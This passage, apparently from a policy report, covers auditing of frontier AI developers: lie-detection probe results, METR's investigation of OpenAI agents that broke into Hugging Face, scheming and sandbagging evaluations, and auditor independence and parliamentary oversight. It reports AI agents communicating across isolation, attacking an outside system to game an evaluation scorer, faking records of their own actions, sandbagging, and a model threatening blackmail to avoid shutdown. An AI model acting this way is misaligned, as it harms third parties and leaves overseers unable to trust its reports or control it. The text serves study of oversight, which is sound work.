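In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for it to audit. On a scale from 0 to 1, larger sets of queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can estimate it.

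The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor asks for the model's response to one case, and the developer secretly supplies its response to another. Scores for this task run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which means every honest response is separated from every fake. Probes that had access to only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score and all its hidden layers raised the task score by about 0.19 on average.

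For the third task, the probes were used to detect lies by four openly available language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they scored 0.98. Mistral was the only one of the four models for which more data could make up for the missing layers.

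Goyal and colleagues then tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie some probes did no better than chance. More access or more data sometimes made detection worse, perhaps because the probes were fitted too closely to the first kind of lie.

The access an auditor needs depends on what she is trying to conclude. If a company refuses to show her its model's internals, she may still be able to complete a fairness audit with more queries. But more queries will not help her rule out that the company is feeding her false answers. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar lesson, in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective and a team with only black-box access did not.

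The exact numbers should not go into a regulation. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used a public set of transcripts rather than a real audit. Some of the reported scores are the best of the 64 runs, so they overstate how well the probes usually did, although a better method might beat them. The study also left out documents, deployment logs and interviews, where an auditor would look for evidence about the company rather than the model.

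### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that takes a long series of actions with little human direction. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about its weaknesses.

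The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

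They could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

From this material they established that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and some took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The evaluation itself contributed, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

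Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, the researchers addressed seven questions but left several larger ones unsettled. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent another incident. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

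Other gaps came from the evidence and how the investigators reviewed it. In around 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked parts of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones. Because nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, they gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

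This was an investigation rather than a full audit, since the researchers had no standard to hold OpenAI to and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. It is also hard to place on the assurance scale, because the visits were shorter than the few weeks typical of AAL-1, yet the researchers read raw reasoning and interviewed staff at a depth that many longer evaluations lack. They had strong evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence about what in training caused it or whether it could happen again.

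METR had already described a fuller investigation in July. The Decoder reported that it would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause, and that it might take weeks or months. It would also require much deeper access. The investigators praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. They disclosed that they had made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions. By October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic.

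### Models that behave differently under test

Every test takes place in some artificial setting, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings in which testers produced them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The agents at OpenAI devoted much of their effort to working out how the scorer would judge them.

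Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Some look for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led people to exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known experiment at Anthropic, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had kept removing its other options until it did something like that. The researchers replied that extreme cases help identify real dangers by showing what a model is capable of, even if they don't prove that it would misbehave in ordinary use.

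That reply is right about capability. If a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into such a network, however contrived the setting. But a single bad act in a contrived setting is poor evidence of how often the model would do the same thing for a customer. A clean result is weak evidence on both counts, since it may only mean that these testers, in the time they had, failed to bring the behaviour out. (It also leaves open how much risk anyone should accept.)

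Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors respond with realistic settings, determined attacks on the safeguards and, at higher assurance levels, a search of the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. They also recommend that companies promise not to train on the auditors' questions, and that auditors consider planting distinctive text in those questions so they can later check whether a model was trained on them. The lie-detection results are a reason not to expect too much from internals alone, because a probe that works on familiar lies may miss new ones. Apollo's check on what OpenAI's models have done during internal use is valuable because records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. But such records cannot reveal a problem before anyone has used the model.

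### Standards that are still immature

Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Without such criteria, two competent firms could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they pass. A company could then choose the firm with the easier test.

Auditors can already verify a factual claim without an agreed standard, and they can compare a company's conduct with its own published policy. That comparison is only as useful as the policy, since a vague promise is easy to keep. Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work, such as AEF-1, which covers matters including independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. AEF-1 can make an evaluation more trustworthy, but it does not settle how strong a safeguard should be.

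Another reply is that waiting for finished standards would delay the experience needed to write them. Auditors who work with several developers learn which tests reveal real problems and which tests companies can pass without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues want stable goals with methods that auditors can revise often, because developers will optimise for any fixed test and the technology changes faster than most standards bodies can. This is a good case for beginning now, and also a reason to treat early audits as findings about particular claims and to be suspicious of any company that presents one as a general certificate of safety.

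### Findings that go out of date

Developers change their models, filters and tools all the time, so an auditor cannot assume, as a bridge inspector can, that the system will be much the same next month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A finding can also become outdated when the company has changed nothing, if attackers discover a new way around the safeguards.

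*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An AAL-2 audit takes at least months, so a developer could replace the model before the auditors finish their report. The paper also found that some conclusions last much longer than others. Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and the rules about who may approve a release change least often. This is another reason to audit the company, since a finding that managers enforce the release procedure may remain valid for several models.

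Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state which model version and safeguard settings each finding covers. The finding would lapse or drop to a lower level if those changed in an important way. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, look again after major releases and serious incidents, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Aviation and information security already have versions of this system, but in AI nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to cancel a finding. If the threshold is too low, auditors will never finish, and if it is too high, companies will keep advertising results for products that have since changed substantially.

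### Internal audit

A developer can also employ internal auditors, who examine its governance, risk management and controls. They report directly to the board of directors so that the managers they examine cannot simply suppress their findings. A chief audit executive proposes what to review, and the board approves the plan. The company may hire outside specialists for some or all of the work, but they still do it for the board.

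Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers need internal auditors because their existing checks concentrate on the model. Writing in December 2025, they found little evidence of independent assurance covering companies' wider governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Internal auditors can stay close to the work all year, and a company risks fewer leaks by showing secrets to its own staff than to outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives boards a reason to want internal audit. Under its eighth commitment, companies that sign must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether internal auditors make the assessment.

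Internal auditing suits a board that wants to know whether its managers are telling it the truth, but it does much less for people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors, on their own, too close to the company to provide credible assurance to others. If Larkfield had employed a good internal auditor, she might have told the board in February that the company's public claim about its safeguards was false. The regulator and the customers would have learned this only if the board told them.

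## Private or government auditors, and who supervises them

Outsiders who cannot rely on a developer's internal auditors need external ones. Other industries use three arrangements. In some industries, private firms do the audits, and a public body licenses the firms and inspects their work. In others, government employees do the audits. The rest divide the work between private firms and government, often giving officials the parts where a mistake would do the most harm.

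### The case for each

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of the auditing because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff or speed. Private firms can pay more than a government department, which matters because most qualified people could earn an AI company's salary. Competing firms will also try different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same problems.

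Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thinks government assessors deserve more consideration. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Khan (2026) reviews the proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and asks why the auditors have to be private. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as the US government does for cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be ready sooner than a private industry that hardly exists yet, and developers wouldn't be paying them. They would also have easier access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors could make sense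 if the number of models to assess grows.

A government assessor needs enough staff, though. OpenAI's proposal also includes a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. Busier evaluators would miss more deadlines, so their evaluations would matter less. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for the American testing center, roughly ten times its current allocation. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than the cost of running the tests.

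Government auditors also lack full independence, because they are independent of the company but not of the government that employs them. The American center's informal reporting to the White House has already raised fears that the government will put pressure on its own auditors. A president who wants American companies to win an AI race has reason to prefer a mild report.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. For each regime, they asked who designed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies did more where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, and the industry had only a few companies. In aviation, public bodies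 are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could do the black-box tests and examine companies' governance and security. In a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, the public bodies might need hundreds of employees.

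The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. An industry may have its current system because of a past scandal or effective lobbying. Still, the recommendation fits Khan's point about numbers. While there are only a handful of developers, a government could plausibly run the most dangerous tests itself, and private firms could do the company-wide work that needs accountants, security specialists and a lot of time.

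### How a paying client affects the findings

Suppose that Larkfield can choose among four audit firms and pays the one it picks £1 million a year. Even if Larkfield never asks for a favourable report, each firm knows that Larkfield will choose again next year and that other developers will hear which auditors were difficult. A reputation for leniency therefore brings in work. Lenient firms can also charge less, because an auditor who has already decided what to conclude can skip much of the testing.

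Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a ban but acknowledge that the auditor may still be thinking about the next contract. The bias may also be unconscious. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier researchers who thought that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

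An auditor who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access. METR's unpaid investigators at OpenAI, for example, made some drafting decisions partly with future invitations in mind. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same problem as long as developers can refuse it access to their models. Public funding would not solve this without a legal right of access.

### The Gujarat experiment

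The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Starting in 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

The rules already contained several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the required work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

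Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they put a randomly chosen half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
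- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

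The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had a sample of those plants back-checked to compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particles in smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard and placed 73% of them in a narrow band just below the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it.

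Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining. Auditors under the new rules still reported some results falsely, placing too many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions and found that plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL, the research network to which the four belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped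 the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. Better auditing therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

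The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors might keep a higher fee without auditing more carefully, and back-checks would do less if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price.

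### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts in off-the-books partnerships. In 2000 it had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so if Andersen upset Enron's managers, it could lose the consulting income as well as the audit fee. Early in 2001, Andersen took one of its accounting specialists off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

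Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as investigators approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Until 2002, American accountants largely policed themselves, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. In July of that year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced that system for auditors of public companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, writes standards for them, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The board is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public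 companies, so the audit firms cannot cut off its funding.

The Act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress required only that the partners leading an audit rotate.

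Congress also kept some of the board's findings secret. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, normally without naming the audited companies. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors cannot tell a firm that had no serious problems from one that fixed several, or judge whether the board was too easily satisfied.

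Confidential inspection plans can be valuable to the firms under inspection. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Its staff improved the files before the inspectors saw them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle the SEC's case.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. It does not have enough staff to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Under a system introduced in 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself. They had to represent the government while Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers.

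Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting some two dozen interviews. In September 2020 the committee's Democratic majority published the final report, which found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did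 not tell the agency.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected to the engineers' conclusions.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX had met the certification requirements. The committee concluded that if a compliant design could be involved in two crashes in five months, the certification system needed repair. An auditor checking the MAX against the existing rules would have had no reason to reach that conclusion.

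Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and companies can face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the agency has to examine new safety-critical features before it delegates their approval. Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate more, in a law that took effect less than a month before the first crash.

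Stein and colleagues identified aviation as the industry in which public bodies were heavily involved throughout the audit. That accurately describes the FAA's formal role, but people inside Boeing made many of the judgements. A government AI tester could end up in much the same position if it relied on a developer's staff to choose the tests or interpret the results.

### Applying the lessons to AI

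Brundage and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the PCAOB, a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Individual auditors would earn a basic qualification and could add specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, so a certificate alone is weak protection. The supervisor also needs to check whether certified auditors report truthfully.

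The closest AI equivalent of a back-check would be to give another team the same access and have it repeat part of the audit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as an inspection method. This would work best for factual claims, such as how much computing power a company used in training. Judgements about safeguards would be harder to check because two competent teams attacking the same model may find different weaknesses, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If the teams disagree, the supervisor has to work out whether one was biased or just less lucky.

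Funding is easier to change. Developers could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and set fees that cover a proper audit. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026. They also don't want auditors to depend heavily on one client. In other professions, concern often starts when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers.

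Random assignment would also be less useful with five developers and a few auditors than it was with hundreds of factories. The important part is taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, which an official can do without a lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would with a frontier developer.

Frequent rotation would lose some of that knowledge. It would also do little good by itself, as Gujarat's three-year limit suggests, because an auditor who must leave one client still wants to appeal to the next. Rotation makes more sense once someone other than the client chooses the replacement.

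Staff will move between developers and auditors regardless of the rules, since few other places teach the necessary skills. Khan thinks a revolving door is nearly unavoidable for a government tester too, and wants cooling-off periods and rules on when staff must withdraw from a case. Brundage and colleagues would apply cooling-off periods in both directions. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee of a developer might still help with a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. This compromise gives up some independence so that the team includes people who know where to look for problems.

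AI auditors are in very short supply. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist organisations testing frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time employees doing that work. They suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and don't work for a developer. They also want limited legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. But if the protection were too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm that a careful audit should have caught.

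Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this kind of auditing. AVERI is a non-profit that works on standards and policy. It does not plan to audit companies itself, so it has no audit clients to please, but some of its money comes from people with ties to the industry. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Its donors included foundations, an AI insurance company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Several people who co-wrote its auditing proposal also work for organisations that could win business if governments required audits. Their experience is valuable, but a legislature should also hear from people without that interest.

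### Supervising the supervisor

A body that supervises auditors can fail too, as the FAA did in supervising Boeing's authorised employees. Putting another panel of experts above an AI supervisor would mean recruiting from the same few hundred people, many of whom have worked together or may want to work for one another later.

Legislators are better suited to overseeing the auditors' supervisor than to testing models. They can ask whether the supervisor has ever withdrawn an auditor's accreditation, how many audits it repeated, and how often the results differed. They can also ask how many of its staff came from developers and where former staff went. If managers overruled an engineer, legislators can summon both and ask why. The House investigators needed technical advice to understand Boeing's software, but much of what they found came from messages, surveys and interviews about how people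 had behaved.

Some of the choices also belong with a legislature because they involve value judgements. Allowing a recent OpenAI employee to audit OpenAI may make the test better but less trusted. Keeping inspection findings secret may get faults repaired sooner, but it leaves the public uninformed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of the supervisor's board, so that no single government could capture it. This would make the supervisor more credible abroad but give each country's legislature less control over it. A parliament that could question the board but not remove it would need some other power, such as refusing to recognise the supervisor's accreditations.

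Legislatures have usually acted only after serious harm. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron's investors had lost their money, and tightened aircraft certification after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Congress can also weaken a supervisor between disasters, when few voters are paying attention. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The provision was part of a tax and spending bill more than a thousand pages long, and the Senate dropped it.

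## What a parliamentary committee can establish

Legislators usually question AI companies, and the officials who oversee them, through a committee. Its members can't test a model themselves, but they can ask an executive whether her company would accept a binding rule, or ask an official what he would do if a company ignored him, and anyone can quote the answers later. This works only if the right people attend and have some reason to answer properly.

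### Invitations, summonses and documents

The rules of the House of Commons allow select committees to "send for persons, papers and records". A committee nearly always begins with an invitation, and most people accept. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a summons, a formal order to attend or hand over documents. If they ignore the summons, the committee has to ask the whole House to act. The House can find them in contempt, meaning that they have obstructed its work.

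A finding of contempt has few practical consequences. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and in July he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

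A summons also has no force abroad. The same committee repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, but he never came. In November 2018, however, the founder of a small American software company visited London with files from its lawsuit against Facebook, and the committee ordered him to hand them over. It then published a selection, although a Californian court had sealed the files. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic work in California, so a British summons could reach them only if they visited, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

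Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 gives witnesses some legal protection by stopping the courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. A former Larkfield engineer who has signed an agreement never to discuss the company's safety tests can still describe them to a select committee, and Larkfield can't use her evidence to sue her in a British court. She loses that protection if she later repeats the story to a journalist, and an American court might not recognise it. She must tell the truth, since misleading a committee is another form of contempt. A committee can put a witness under oath, which makes lying a crime, but British committees rarely do.

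By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others, but no such convention covers companies.

### American subpoenas and the Hawley investigation

Committees of the US Congress have a stronger tool in the subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. Anyone who defies one risks prosecution for a crime that carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. But Congress can't prosecute anyone itself. The full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the Justice Department, which answers to the President and decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but this may take years. Witnesses may still refuse to incriminate themselves.

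A subpoena normally needs the support of the majority party, whose members chair the committees and can outvote the minority. Minority members can write letters, but a company may answer late or only in part. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August 2026. OpenAI supplied some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

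Josh Hawley, a Republican, is better placed because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation into the same attack with a six-page letter to Altman. He asked 16 questions and told OpenAI to produce answers and documents by 1 October, as Reuters reported in CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity", and asked it to disclose every incident in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

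METR's investigators had not tried to answer either question. They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, although they noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. A senator doesn't need the company's agreement to ask about a longer period or about what managers knew.

Hawley relied on METR's report for the scale of the attack but went further than its findings. He wrote of "evidence" that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue, and called this "reckless". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that METR had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment was limited and cited its gaps, including the investigators' inability to question the main model, as a reason to ask for more information. His questions may well produce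 the missing evidence, but he announced part of his conclusion before he received the answers. That is fairly normal for a politician, though it would be a serious fault in an auditor.

Hawley's letter was a request, and compelling OpenAI to answer would take a subpoena. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, doubted that OpenAI would comply and saw the investigation as a mild concession to public opposition rather than a path to regulation. CNA and Mother Jones both reported before the deadline, so their accounts don't show whether OpenAI met it. Hawley was not the only senator seeking information. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands from Republicans and Democrats.

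### Trying to arrange a meeting with AISI

The British committee that later called for a new AI regulator spent part of the summer of 2026 trying to meet AISI, the government's own testers. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September. According to Byrne's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee had asked for a meeting in July, and AISI had not confirmed it until that week. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when the members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to the AI minister.

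Byrne gives only one side of the dispute, and the cause may have been just bad scheduling. He said the meeting was central to an inquiry on AI, business and the workforce that the committee was trying to finish. No statute requires AISI to report to Parliament. Under the government's rules, officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers, who normally decide which official attends. In practice, the committee depends on AISI's cooperation to learn its findings, and AISI depends on OpenAI's cooperation to produce them.

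De Zoete gave evidence in public five weeks after the letter, at a hearing that also included the companies his staff test.

### The hearing of 13 October

The committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, it sent them ten questions on topics such as compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and personal liability for executives who approve a release. The committee had only invited the companies, although LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" them. All four companies sent representatives.

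The companies sent people who deal with governments. Lord Booth-Smith runs policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Anthropic, and Tom Duff Gordon does the same at OpenAI. Owen Larter handles public policy at Google DeepMind, and Rob Sherman is Meta's vice-president for global policy. They can commit a company to a position, but they are less likely to know how an engineer responded to a worrying test result. Booth-Smith also sits in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee cannot compel a peer to attend.

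UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four former employees of AI companies at two o'clock, four AI companies at three, and AISI and senior officials at four. This schedule allowed about 15 minutes per company, including questions.

#### The former employees

According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving told the committee about leaving frontier developers over safety concerns. The members immediately put their evidence to the companies. This order was sensible because, if the companies had gone first, they could have given prepared accounts of their safety processes and left before anyone contradicted them.

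The committee's hearings brought out information that tests of a model would not reveal. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, former employees questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

Testimony from former employees still needs checking. They may describe a company as it was two years ago, and people who resign over safety are unlikely to be typical of the staff who stayed. Some of their claims would be easy to check. If they say a contract stops employees from raising concerns, the committee can ask the company for a copy. Checking a claim about the company's culture would take many more witnesses, preferably including some current employees.

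#### The four companies

The companies differed on how far safety rules should be compulsory. Infobae reports that Booth-Smith said they should be, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon, more cautiously, said that some elements should be compulsory, beginning with incident reporting, and that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models.

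A member asked Larter whether Google DeepMind supported a compulsory legal framework, and he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed Britain's having regulators for particular sectors to build on. Neither man said his company would oppose a law, but both avoided endorsing one, although two competitors who were present had just done so.

Sherman's answer was consistent with what he told a different committee in February. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* quotes him calling the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and reports that he praised AISI and wanted regulatory standards to be more alike around the world. Meta's position hadn't obviously changed, but the October hearing made it possible to compare it with the positions three rivals gave the same afternoon.

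Infobae reports that Byrne told Wired this contrast was the purpose of the session, and that he wanted to show voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair is entitled to a view, but a committee that holds a hearing to prove a point may not look hard for evidence against it, such as cases in which voluntary testing worked.

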